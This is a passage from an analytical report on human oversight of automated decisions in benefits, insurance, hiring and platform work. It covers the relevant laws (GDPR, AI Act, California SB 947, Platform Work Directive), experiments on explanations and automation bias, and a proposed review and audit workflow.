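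A coordinator at naviHealth could change only one patient's stay at a time. Approving a longer stay would have helped that patient, but it wouldn't have changed the next prediction or the 1% target. If hundreds of coordinators had approved longer stays together, the company might have had to abandon the target, since it could hardly have dismissed them all. But they would have needed organisation as well as courage, and an employee who sees only their own cases may not know that colleagues disagree too.

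Palmen had no individual file to override, but if her managers had followed her advice in 2017, they would have compensated a whole group of parents, and the same reasoning might have helped others. Any of several people above her could have taken the memo to the head of the tax administration, just as a senior official in Australia could have insisted on Kimber's original warning. Her case supports the narrower claim that courage at senior levels could have changed thousands of files, though by withdrawing a policy rather than overriding individual decisions.

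Employees also had an effect by giving evidence to outsiders. Internal messages and tips from naviHealth staff helped STAT report on the target. The court has since ordered UnitedHealth to produce records that could show how it treated employees who missed their targets. Taylor's emails became evidence for the royal commission. The evidence came too late for most of the people harmed. Taylor testified more than six years after she first objected.

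Palmen later became the state secretary responsible for compensating the parents, which gave her the authority she had lacked in 2017. In September 2025, an internal memo warned that parents were not receiving all the relevant documents about their cases. Her ministry said that the memo had "never reached" her, according to de Kruif's report for the broadcaster RTL, *Memo over niet-verstrekken toeslagenstukken bereikte staatssecretaris Palmen niet*.

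## What does the law require of the human reviewer?

Colleen Taylor could see that Robodebt was producing false debts, but she had no power to stop them. Laws on automated decisions mostly deal with whether a human takes part at all. Some also require that person to have the authority to reject the system's output. Of the laws discussed here, only the European Union's Platform Work Directive expressly protects reviewers from dismissal for using that authority. Most EU countries missed the 2 December 2026 deadline for putting it into national law.

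### A human somewhere in the process

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the outcome and ask for a human to intervene.

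Because of the word "solely", an agency could try to avoid the rule by having an officer click "confirm" on each of 1,000 stopped payments and claiming that a human made every decision. European data protection authorities rejected this in guidelines from 2018, which call for oversight by somebody with the authority and competence to change the decision. But outsiders can rarely tell how carefully an officer reviewed each decision.

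In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed a related gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the agency had calculated the score, it declined to give details, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to lend. Otherwise the applicant could not have obtained an explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and Article 22 would not have covered the agency that could.

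The court did not put a number on "strongly". Suppose 100 people apply to a bank with scores below its usual cutoff. If the staff refuse 97 of them, the score has in effect determined the outcome. If they read everyone's payslips and approve 40, it probably hasn't. The override rate is useful evidence of how much the bank relies on the score, but it doesn't show whether the staff chose the right 40. A bank that wanted to avoid Article 22 would have a reason to encourage overrides whether or not they were right.

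The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its paper *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) suggests that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is making the decisions and arrange its oversight accordingly. The paper's example is HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers formally chose between custody and rehabilitation, but in practice they often followed the tool.

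The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" when a person's active involvement improves the decisions rather than being a formality. This definition is guidance, not a legal interpretation, and it is stricter than a test of whether the reviewer has authority. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied would not meet it, although they had full authority to overrule the algorithm and often did.

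### A human decision after an automated selection

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can make regulations that define the test further. The Act gives organisations more freedom to automate significant decisions than Article 22 did, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about these decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request.

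AI can influence a case before any human makes a decision, as in a trial at the Department for Work and Pensions, the British benefits department. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that in 2026 the department was testing a machine learning model that helps choose which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, undergo a Targeted Case Review. Staff then check the claim and decide whether to change or stop the payment. The department said that staff would always make these decisions and that it would consider alternatives if the model performed poorly.

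The staff's involvement in the payment decision may well be meaningful. Unlike a bank that refuses a loan because of a score, they examine evidence from the claimant that the model never had. But the model has already influenced who has to produce that evidence. According to the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group critical of the scheme, only 21% of reviews find a payment error. At that rate, 79% of the people reviewed would go through the process although their payments were correct. A careful officer can make sure that none of them loses money, but can't give back the time or undo the worry. The 21% figure describes reviews in general, though, and a good model could raise it by choosing fewer people whose claims are correct.

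The lab also said that the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. Suppose a model selects 600 of 10,000 honest disabled claimants for review, and 200 of 10,000 other honest claimants. Even if officers judge every case correctly and no honest claimant loses a payment, disabled claimants face three times as many needless reviews. The officer who signs off a decision can't remove this disparity, because it arises when the model selects cases.

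Whether the selection falls under the Act depends on whether it counts as a significant decision. The department could argue that choosing a claim for review takes nothing from anyone. Claimants could reply that an intrusive review is itself a burden. For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 people who had undergone a review. They describe it as the first empirical study of a scheme that will reach millions.

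Official answers can be accurate without mentioning the selection of claims for review. Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of these referrals staff had upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic, such as age or disability. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This is consistent with the trial, because a case review is not a fraud investigation. The reply gave no figures by protected characteristic, which an MP would need to judge whether the burden falls evenly.

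### A human with the authority to say no

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act describes the reviewer's powers in more detail than the GDPR does. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret the output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, or stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

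The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Once it applies, Article 14 will guarantee that an officer can override the system, but that does not make an override likely. A developer can build an override button and a warning about automation bias without knowing whether the agency will give its officers two minutes per file or twenty. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, an explicit warning about discrimination did not stop recruiters from following the system's bias. *Better Together?* criticises how the Act divides oversight duties between developers and users, and its lack of rules on how organisations should arrange oversight or how long it should last. It adds that the Act's 144 pages mention fairness only five times and never define it in the binding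 text, so overseers get little help in deciding what counts as an unfair output.

California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, gives the reviewer's conclusion more direct force. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely on one primarily, they must have a human corroborate the decision. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) bars an employer from using the output if the reviewer concludes that it is "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", or if nobody can corroborate it.

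The law allows a reviewer to corroborate a decision using only "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" (ADS stands for automated decision system). Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a packer because her scanner was idle for 90 minutes. A supervisor can open the scanner log, find 90 idle minutes, and stop there. If the packer had spent those minutes looking after a colleague who had collapsed, the log would not show it. The law does not require the supervisor to interview witnesses, though the supervisor may do so and could then reject the output as incomplete. A version from June 2026 required the reviewer to carry out an "independent investigation", according to an analysis by the California Legislature, but the final text does not.

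The packer may also have no chance to explain in time, because she receives notice that the employer relied on an automated system only when she learns of the decision. SB 7, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in October 2025, would have required employers to disclose to workers in advance which systems they used to make decisions about them, according to *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026).

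SB 947 also gives legal effect only to the reviewer's conclusions about the output. If a supervisor finds the score accurate and complete but considers dismissal too harsh for a single bad week, the employer can ignore that view. A reviewer who wants to help the packer must therefore recast the objection as a finding about the data or persuade the employer by other means.

Once someone has shown in a legal proceeding that an employer used an automated system for a decision, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or did not rely primarily on the system. But the civil penalty is $500 per violation. If the state catches one violation in twenty, the expected penalty is $25, which is what half an hour of a supervisor's time costs at $50 an hour. Courts can order other remedies, but only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. The successive drafts in CalMatters'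 *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed a provision that would have let workers sue for damages.

### Doctors who must review medical denials

Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires the medical director to "individually review the denial" before an insurer denies a claim because the care was not medically necessary. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". The same rule covers requests to approve treatment in advance. The law took effect after 30 June 2026.

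The law never mentions AI, although people often list it among laws that restrict AI. An earlier version from the Arizona Legislature would have banned using AI to deny care on medical grounds. The final wording restricts software less, but it is broader because it applies equally to a nurse's recommendation or a printed guideline. This makes some sense, because a director who signs whatever a colleague suggests protects patients no better than one who does the same with a computer.

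The word "solely" causes the same difficulty here as in the GDPR, because a medical director who reads a predicted discharge date and then glances at the patient's age has not relied solely on the prediction. UnitedHealth already denies that its physicians rely on nH Predict, so by its own account a rule like Arizona's would change little.

Under Nebraska's law, AI can't be the sole basis for a denial, while a Texas law prohibits the use of an automated system to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination", according to the American Medical Association. The Texas wording seems to cover a denial based partly on a predicted discharge date, but it is less clear whether it covers software that only influences when a doctor looks at the case. Washington's law, in force since 11 June 2026, requires a licensed professional to evaluate the specific clinical issues in the request, according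 to The National Law Review.

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, said in KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance* that most of the state legislation he had seen requires a human to sign off without specifying what that means. He also said that states can't regulate the "self-insured" plans that many employers use. A patient's right to a doctor's judgment may therefore depend on how the employer pays for its health plan, even though that doesn't affect how easily the software can be wrong about the patient.

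### A human whom the law protects

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo that organise work through apps. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account, or make a decision that does similar harm. The company must also employ enough people to oversee its automated systems, and these reviewers must have the competence, training and authority to override the systems' decisions. The directive protects reviewers from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this job.

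Suppose a reviewer at a delivery company reverses 30 of 100 recommended suspensions, and her manager dismisses her for exceeding a target of 10 reversals. The directive gives her a strong argument against the dismissal. But the manager might say he dismissed her because 25 of the 30 reversals were mistakes. The directive protects people who carry out their oversight duties, and she and the manager could disagree about whether careless overriding counts as carrying out those duties. Neither can prove much unless someone has checked which reversals were right.

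The directive also requires companies to evaluate, at least every two years, how automated decisions affect workers, including whether workers receive equal treatment. They must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. If it finds a high risk of discrimination or that decisions have infringed workers' rights, the company must take steps to prevent such decisions in future, including changing or abandoning the system where appropriate. One reviewer's concern can then lead to a correction for everyone, at least if the evaluation identifies the problem.

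For most reviewers, these rights do not yet exist in practice. A directive generally can't be enforced against a private company until the country has adopted national rules. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had done so by the deadline, according to an EUobserver survey reported in 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive. In late November, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) counted eight countries, including Germany, that had not published a draft. A European Commission spokesperson said most countries had not yet reported any national measures, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). The Commission can sue late countries, but this takes time.

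The directive also applies only to platform companies, so the benefits officer, the nurse and the recruiter need another source of protection. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report violations of the Act. Those rules would protect an officer who reports that her agency has disabled the override function, but no comparable provision protects an officer whose manager thinks she overrides too often.

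SB 947 prohibits retaliation against employees who use their rights under the law, allege a violation or help to enforce it. This mainly protects the person facing dismissal. A supervisor who tells the Labor Commissioner that the company used an AI output she had rejected should be covered too. But if the company demotes her just for rejecting outputs, she would have to argue that her review helped to enforce the law. This is plausible because the law covers assistance "in any manner", but the text does not mention reviewers.

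### Should agencies have to show that oversight works?

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that requiring a human reviewer can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, but that the requirement still makes a flawed system look acceptable. For example, an agency that could not defend letting software stop people's benefits can defend it by promising that an officer will check its decisions. If something goes wrong, the officer can end up as the moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the system's failure.

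England's 2020 A-level grading supports part of this argument. The exam regulator, Ofqual, had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied its algorithm. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Such a group may reassure the public without protecting students.

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the agency's justification and evidence through a democratic process. For the housing claims, the agency might give officers 500 old files, including 50 with known errors, and count how many errors they correct and how many sound decisions they overturn. If they corrected only 5 of the 50, the agency could not present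 the officers' sign-off as a safeguard.

None of the laws discussed here requires such a test, before or after a system comes into use, though some require checks on the software. Colorado's HB 1139, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires periodic audits of the accuracy of insurers' AI, according to Becker's list *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026*. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* describes legislation with a similar duty to review a tool's outcomes. But the software's accuracy doesn't show how well reviewers correct its errors. If 50 of an insurer's 1,000 proposed denials were wrong, the software's accuracy is 95% whether the insurer's doctors corrected 45 of those errors or 5. The Platform Work Directive's evaluations come closer because they cover the effects of decisions on workers, but a company could complete one without calculating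 how often its reviewers' overrides were right.

Green's proposal has drawbacks. Officers who know they are being tested will probably read files more carefully than usual, so an agency could pass the test without protecting claimants in its daily work. A strict burden of proof could also keep agencies from using helpful systems. In Northampton County, children at high risk received more help when supervisors could see a score. If the county had first had to prove that its oversight worked, supervisors might have had to decide without one.

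*Better Together?* argues that accountability is another reason to require a reviewer, even where tests show little effect on accuracy. Liability is meant to compensate the victim and deter others, but software can't pay compensation or fear the consequences. With a named reviewer, the affected person has someone who must justify the decision. A claimant whose payment has stopped can tell an officer about the letter in the file, and the officer can restore the payment that afternoon. Even if officers miss most errors on their own, they may correct many more once claimants point them out.

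This reply works only if the person who answers can also change the outcome, and the laws differ on that. The Platform Work Directive requires a contact person with authority to deal with the worker's questions and, when a worker asks for a review, a written reply within two weeks. SB 947 requires only that the notice name somebody who can provide "more information about the decision". That person need not be the reviewer or have any power to reinstate the employee.

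The law could require an agency both to meet Green's test and to provide a human reviewer. These requirements conflict only when the reviewers fail the test. The agency should then keep someone whom claimants can reach and who can reverse a decision, but it should stop citing that person as a reason to trust the software.

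## How can a workflow help people correct the right decisions?

An agency can change how often its reviewers override decisions just by changing what they see on the screen, but getting them to override the right ones is harder. A popular proposal is to have the software explain its recommendations so that reviewers can spot bad reasons. Explanations did not raise overall accuracy in either of two experiments that tested them on decisions about people where bias was a concern.

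### Explanations that highlight gender

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022; final version 2024), Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl asked 600 people recruited online to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. Participants earned five pence for each correct answer. Recruiters do something similar when they search the web for candidates, and software that helps them tends to mistake women professors for teachers. In the experiment, the AI wrongly recommended "teacher" for three women who were professors and "professor" for three men who were teachers.

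A third of the participants saw only the recommendations. The others also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced each recommendation. The researchers had trained two simple statistical models, one on job-related words such as "faculty" and "kindergarten" and the other on words associated with gender, such as "husband" and "dance". They chose biographies on which the two models agreed, so all participants received the same recommendations and only the highlighted words differed.

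Participants were right 59.5% of the time without highlights, 56.9% with job-related words highlighted and 58.0% with gendered words highlighted, but these differences were not significant. Following every AI recommendation would have made them right 57% of the time. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's summary from the University of Texas, reports that people who saw gendered words highlighted overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw job-related ones.

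Participants who saw gendered words rated the AI's fairness 2.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.5 for those who saw job-related words. Participants who gave the lowest ratings overrode 52% of recommendations, and those who gave the highest overrode 31%. But people overrode more correct recommendations as well as more mistaken ones, so the gendered words made them more willing to override without making them better at spotting mistakes. Seeing "she" highlighted may give people a reason to distrust the model, but it doesn't help them work out whether a particular woman is a professor.

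Highlighting gendered words made the errors more equal between women and men. Without highlights, people mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers but 21.9% of the men, a gap of about 19 points. Highlighting gendered words reduced the gap to 9.7 points, while highlighting job-related words widened it.

A gap in error rates between women and men can shrink even if nobody gets better at finding mistakes. The AI misclassified three of the four women professors and none of the three men, a gap of 75 points. Overriding 30% of its recommendations at random would reduce the gap to 30 points on average, with 53% accuracy. Overriding 40% at random would reduce it to 15 points, with 51% accuracy. The real participants did better because they had read the biographies. Still, the gendered words narrowed the gap in much the same way, because participants labeled more women as professors, whether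 or not they were, and more men as teachers.

A company could also use this effect to discourage overrides. If the company highlighted only neutral words, a biased system would look fairer and reviewers would override it less often, even though its recommendations hadn't changed.

The participants were not recruiters, and they could not look for facts beyond the biography. Other kinds of explanation may work better, especially ones that include something a reviewer can check.

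### A warning about racial bias in parole decisions

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) showed people directly how biased an AI was supposed to be. The 48 participants were American non-experts, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. They saw each parole candidate's photograph and criminal record and decided whether to grant parole. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's bias between Black and white candidates, in varying order.

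The researchers based the profiles on real records from Broward County, Florida. They copied each criminal history to candidates of both races and sexes, so neither race nor sex predicted reoffending. They also simulated the AI, making its recommendations right exactly half the time and using a random number generator to produce the bias shown in the chart.

| | Alone | With AI advice | With advice and chart |
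|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Correct decisions | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Parole denials that were correct | 45.3% | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Accuracy gap by race, in points | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Accuracy gap by sex, in points | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap expected from chance alone, in points | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the chart made decisions fairer, but the last row, which is not from their paper, gives a reason to doubt this. They ignored the direction of each participant's gap so that one person's bias against Black candidates would not cancel out another's bias against white candidates. This also stops chance errors from cancelling out. A participant deciding alone saw four candidates of each race, so one extra mistake about either group created a gap of 25 points. With the chart, participants saw 16 of each, so one extra mistake created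 a gap of about 6 points.

The last row shows the average gap for an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time. It falls about as steeply as the reported gaps, so the results match what we would expect if nobody was biased and the chart had no effect. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the different numbers of decisions would not matter significantly. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with this calculation. Giving every participant the same number of decisions in each condition would have avoided the problem.

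The improvement in parole denials is doubtful for a similar reason. Half the candidates had reoffended, so if participants were right 60% of the time overall, more than half of their denials must have been correct. The reported 45.3% can be below half only because it averages each participant's percentage of correct denials, which may be based on just one or two denials.

The chart did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI, and it lowered their rating of the system's usability from 73 to 65 out of 100. Its contents were random, so it could not have helped anyone find wrong recommendations. A chart based on a real audit might be more useful, but this experiment did not test one.

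### Showing the evidence without the answer

A simpler change, showing people the evidence an AI has gathered but not its verdict, has better support. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested this in a fact-checking experiment, using claims about which the AI was unsure. When the hidden verdict was right, people who saw the evidence were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without this help. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, which is not a significant difference. This was the only kind of help in the experiment that improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong.

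*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that seeing a model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but brought no significant gain when it was wrong. Having people answer smaller parts of the question, without seeing the model's answers, avoided this imbalance. But when the model was right, they were about 25 points less accurate than people who saw the two answers.

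Direct answers may also make people worse at finding later errors. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared chatbots that gave instructions, answers or both. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that people came to rely more on assistance that gave direct answers, and then missed even its obvious errors. The 2026 article does not give the size of these effects.

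*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) offers similar evidence. In one experiment, 61% of the people with an AI assistant said they mainly used it to get answers. When they later worked without it, their solve rate was 11 percentage points lower than before they had used the AI, and they skipped more tasks. However, they had chosen how to use the assistant, and solving a problem alone is different from spotting someone else's mistake. It is still unclear whether officers who have reviewed files for years would lose their skill.

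### What people want from the job of overseer

Reviewers who find the work pointless will probably do it badly, whatever the screen shows them. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 12 computer scientists and psychologists who had graded student work. Participants had 20 minutes to check a language model's grades for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

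Most started by regrading everything, but they found this frustrating and soon realised it was impossible. They then thought of better ways to choose what to check, such as looking at answers with full marks or none, unusual answers, and students who had narrowly failed. Some preferred answers that were easy or fun to check.

One participant looked for answers with too many points and felt bad about taking points away. Another looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed and found this more satisfying, because "too many points do not hurt the student". The second approach is altruistic oversight, but it corrects only grades that are too low. If students compete for a scholarship, an overly generous grade can hurt another student.

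Participants wanted to know exactly what their role was and where the AI was weak. They also wanted their work to matter and to have contact with colleagues. In their sketches of a better screen, one group separated finding errors from fixing them, and another added a board for sharing odd answers. Two groups left out the button for accepting each grade because it encouraged them to regrade everything. Some wanted the AI to behave like a friendly coworker, though Faas and colleagues warn that this could increase bias.

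The workshops produced only paper sketches, so we don't know whether these screens would help people find more errors. A benefits agency can't copy all of them, because somebody has to approve each suspended payment. But it could replace "Do you accept the recommendation?" with "Where does this person live, and which document shows it?"

### Letting software choose which cases people decide

The workshop participants chose cases by guesswork, but software can learn to choose them from past results. In *learning to defer*, a system passes a case to a person when the person's expected error is lower than its own. Developers train it on past cases for which they know the system's output, the reviewer's decision and the correct answer. For a new case x, the system estimates its own chance of error, m(x), and the reviewer's, r(x), and defers when

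r(x) + c < m(x)

Here c is the reviewer's time, expressed on the same scale as the errors. If wrongly stopping a payment does more harm than wrongly continuing it, developers should also give that error more weight.

This differs from passing on every case the software is unsure about, as in the fact-checking experiment. An officer who has the claimant's letter may do better than the software even when the software is confident, while an officer who has only the same out-of-date register may do worse even when the software is unsure.

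Learning to defer can fail a group that reviewers are biased against. Suppose the software's decisions are uncertain in 400 cases, and reviewing costs nothing. The table shows how many errors the software and the officers would make.

| Doubtful cases | Software's errors | Officers' errors |
|---|---|---|
| 300 homeowners | 45 (15%) | 18 (6%) |
| 100 renters | 15 (15%) | 24 (24%) |
| All 400 | 60 (15%) | 42 (10.5%) |

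If the system uses only the officers' average error rate, it sends all 400 cases to them, because their 10.5% is lower than the AI's 15%. Total errors fall from 60 to 42, which a manager who looked only at the total would call a success, but errors about renters rise from 15 to 24.

A system that estimated the officers' error separately for each group would decide the renters' cases itself. Errors for renters would fall from 24 to 15, and total errors would fall to 33. But only homeowners' cases would then go to a person, so a renter with a letter about a recent move would have nobody to show it to. Binns feared a similar outcome when he warned against keeping human discretion for the privileged.

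Even this works only if somebody checks the suspensions that officers uphold. If nobody does, and 16 of the officers' 24 errors about renters go undetected, their error rate appears to be 8% and the system sends them the renters after all. The agency also has to address the officers' bias directly, for example by requiring the same evidence from both groups.

### A workflow for suspending a payment

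Suppose the benefits agency's software proposes 1,000 suspensions a day, many because two registers list different addresses for the same person. In the table, a step is "tested" if an experiment compared it with an alternative, though on a different task. It is "inferred" if related evidence or a calculation supports it, and "untested" if none of the studies discussed so far compared it with an alternative.

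| Step | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases | An officer reviews every proposed suspension, and the payment continues until then | Inferred |
| First look | The officer sees the documents without the recommendation | Tested |
| Recommendation | It appears after the officer records a provisional decision | Inferred |
| Grounds | A short list says when the officer may override | Untested |
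| Reason | The officer names the deciding fact and document, whether accepting or overriding | Untested |
| Second reviewer | A colleague who does not know the first decision reviews some cases again | Inferred |
| Pattern report | Repeated errors go to a team that does not run the system | Inferred |
| Halt | That team can pause one type of suspension | Untested |

The payment continues until the review because a family can fall behind on rent within weeks. The law may require a meaningful human review anyway. The EDPS recommends that welfare software alert a person when income records conflict or when a claimant reports hardship without documents. The agency could send these cases to the officers who have handled similar ones best, as long as it checks the officers' accuracy separately for each group.

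Reviewing every case also gives officers more chances to overturn correct suspensions. The agency should therefore stop proposing suspensions on weak evidence. If only one in five address mismatches justifies a suspension, the software should send the claimant a letter instead.

The officer first sees the claim, the claimant's letters, and both registers, with the date of each entry. The screen shows the recommendation and the fact behind it, such as "the two registers give different addresses", only after the officer records a provisional decision. The officer can check this fact more easily than highlighted words or a general warning about bias.

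Making a provisional decision before seeing the AI's recommendation should reduce automation bias, but it may encourage algorithm aversion. In Colorado, child protection teams usually made up their minds before seeing a score and then criticised the score if it conflicted with their decision. If the recommendation and the provisional decision conflict, the officer should therefore have to settle the disputed fact, by phoning the claimant if necessary, and not just make a general complaint about the software.

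An officer could override a decision because a record is wrong or out of date, because the evidence does not show a breach of the rules, or because the rule did not foresee the claimant's situation. The last reason leaves room for justice in individual cases, such as when a claimant missed a deadline while nursing a dying parent. Thinking the claimant seems respectable would not be a valid reason. The list of reasons needs an "other" option with space for an explanation, because officers who think a suspension is unjust may otherwise falsely report a data error.

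Kentucky's judges had to give a reason for overriding a recommendation, but a phrase such as "flight risk" was enough. A more useful record would cite specific evidence, such as a letter of 3 May about a move and a register entry that dates from January. Officers should have to be equally specific when they accept a recommendation, or accepting will always be quicker.

Second reviews take up officers' time, so the agency might limit them to 100 randomly chosen cases a day. Suppose 10 of these suspensions are wrong, and each officer catches 60% of the wrong ones and overturns 10% of the correct ones. If the two officers' mistakes are unrelated, at least one of them will catch 8.4 of the 10 errors on average, compared with 6 for one officer alone. They will also disagree about 21 of the 100 cases, which a senior officer must settle. The benefit will be smaller if both officers trust the same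 inaccurate register.

Pattern reports help because one officer seldom sees enough cases to recognise a rare error. An officer who handles 35 cases a day will meet an error that affects one case in 200 slightly less than once a week, while all the officers together will meet it 25 times a week. They will notice the pattern sooner if they can read each other's reports and add their own cases. The reports should go to a separate team with a deadline for replying, since the Australian and Dutch warnings went to people responsible for the practices in question.

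For example, that team should be able to pause every suspension based on the faulty register while other suspensions continue. The agency can decide in advance what error rate justifies a pause, using the same comparison of harms that applies to single overrides. It must also prevent its own managers from interfering with the team's power to pause decisions. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to override it, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

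### How many officers this takes

At 12 minutes each, 1,000 reviews take 200 hours. If each officer spends seven hours a day on reviews, the agency needs about 29 officers, before allowing for holidays, illness and training. The 100 second reviews add another 20 hours, or nearly three more officers, and the senior officer also needs time for the disagreements.

Four officers would have under two minutes per case, which is perhaps enough to compare two addresses but not to phone a claimant or read a long file. At 12 minutes per case, they could review only 140 cases a day. Under the rule that payments continue until a review, the agency would then suspend at most 140 payments a day, so the shortage of staff would delay savings instead of harming claimants. A manager might respond by cutting the time per case, so the agency could set a minimum that only the separate team can change.

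Twelve minutes is an assumption, and the right figure depends on the files. An agency could find it by testing officers on old cases with known errors under different time limits. If they catch 60% of the errors in 12 minutes and 62% in 20, the extra time is probably not worth it. If they catch only 20% in two minutes, a system that defers to officers who had two minutes, based on their accuracy with 12, underestimates how often they are wrong.

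### Auditing the overrides

The EDPS cites an audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure alone doesn't show whether the officers were judging well or approving everything that looked normal.

Rechecking a sample of both overrides and acceptances would help show whether people are correcting the right decisions. Suppose officers review 20,000 proposed suspensions in a month, override 3,000 and accept 17,000. Auditors recheck 300 randomly chosen cases from each group, without knowing what the software recommended or what the officer decided.

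| | Decisions | Sample | Suspension was wrong | Estimate for the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 3,000 | 300 | 120 | 1,200 errors corrected |
| Accepted | 17,000 | 300 | 14 | about 790 errors missed |

Officers were right in 40% of their overrides and caught about 60% of the wrong suspensions. An audit of overrides alone would have missed hundreds of people who wrongly lost their payments. The estimate of 790 is rough because it comes from a sample with 14 errors, and the true figure for the month could plausibly be anywhere from about 450 to 1,300. If each recheck takes an hour, the audit requires slightly more than four full-time staff.

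Comparing groups by override rate can be misleading. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 suspensions of renters, of which 200 are wrong, and 1,000 of homeowners, of which 100 are wrong. Officers override 150 in each group, and half of those overrides are right. The override rate and precision are the same for both groups, but officers catch 75% of the wrong suspensions of homeowners and only 37.5% of those of renters. Auditors should compare the share of errors caught and the share of correct suspensions overturned. They may need to sample extra cases from small groups to make these comparisons reliable.

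Random samples are also likely to miss rare disasters. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* warns that average performance can hide uncommon but severe failures. If one accepted suspension in 5,000 leads to an eviction, a sample of 300 has only about a 6% chance of including one. The auditors should look for such cases directly by checking complaints and successful appeals and by contacting housing charities. A sample also helps only the people in it, so an agency that finds a faulty register should search for everyone the fault affected and repay them.

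An agency can plant errors to check whether its staff are paying attention. Airport security software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images and tells screeners at once whether they found them. A benefits agency could similarly add 20 invented files with known errors each day, provided that no real claimant's payment depends on them. This would matter more as the agency's AI improved. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, describes an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 résumés. Those who received better AI recommendations assessed the résumés less accurately than those who received worse ones, apparently because they put in less effort. Planted files can reveal such a drop in attention early, but officers may learn to recognise them, and the files contain only errors that somebody at the agency has thought of.

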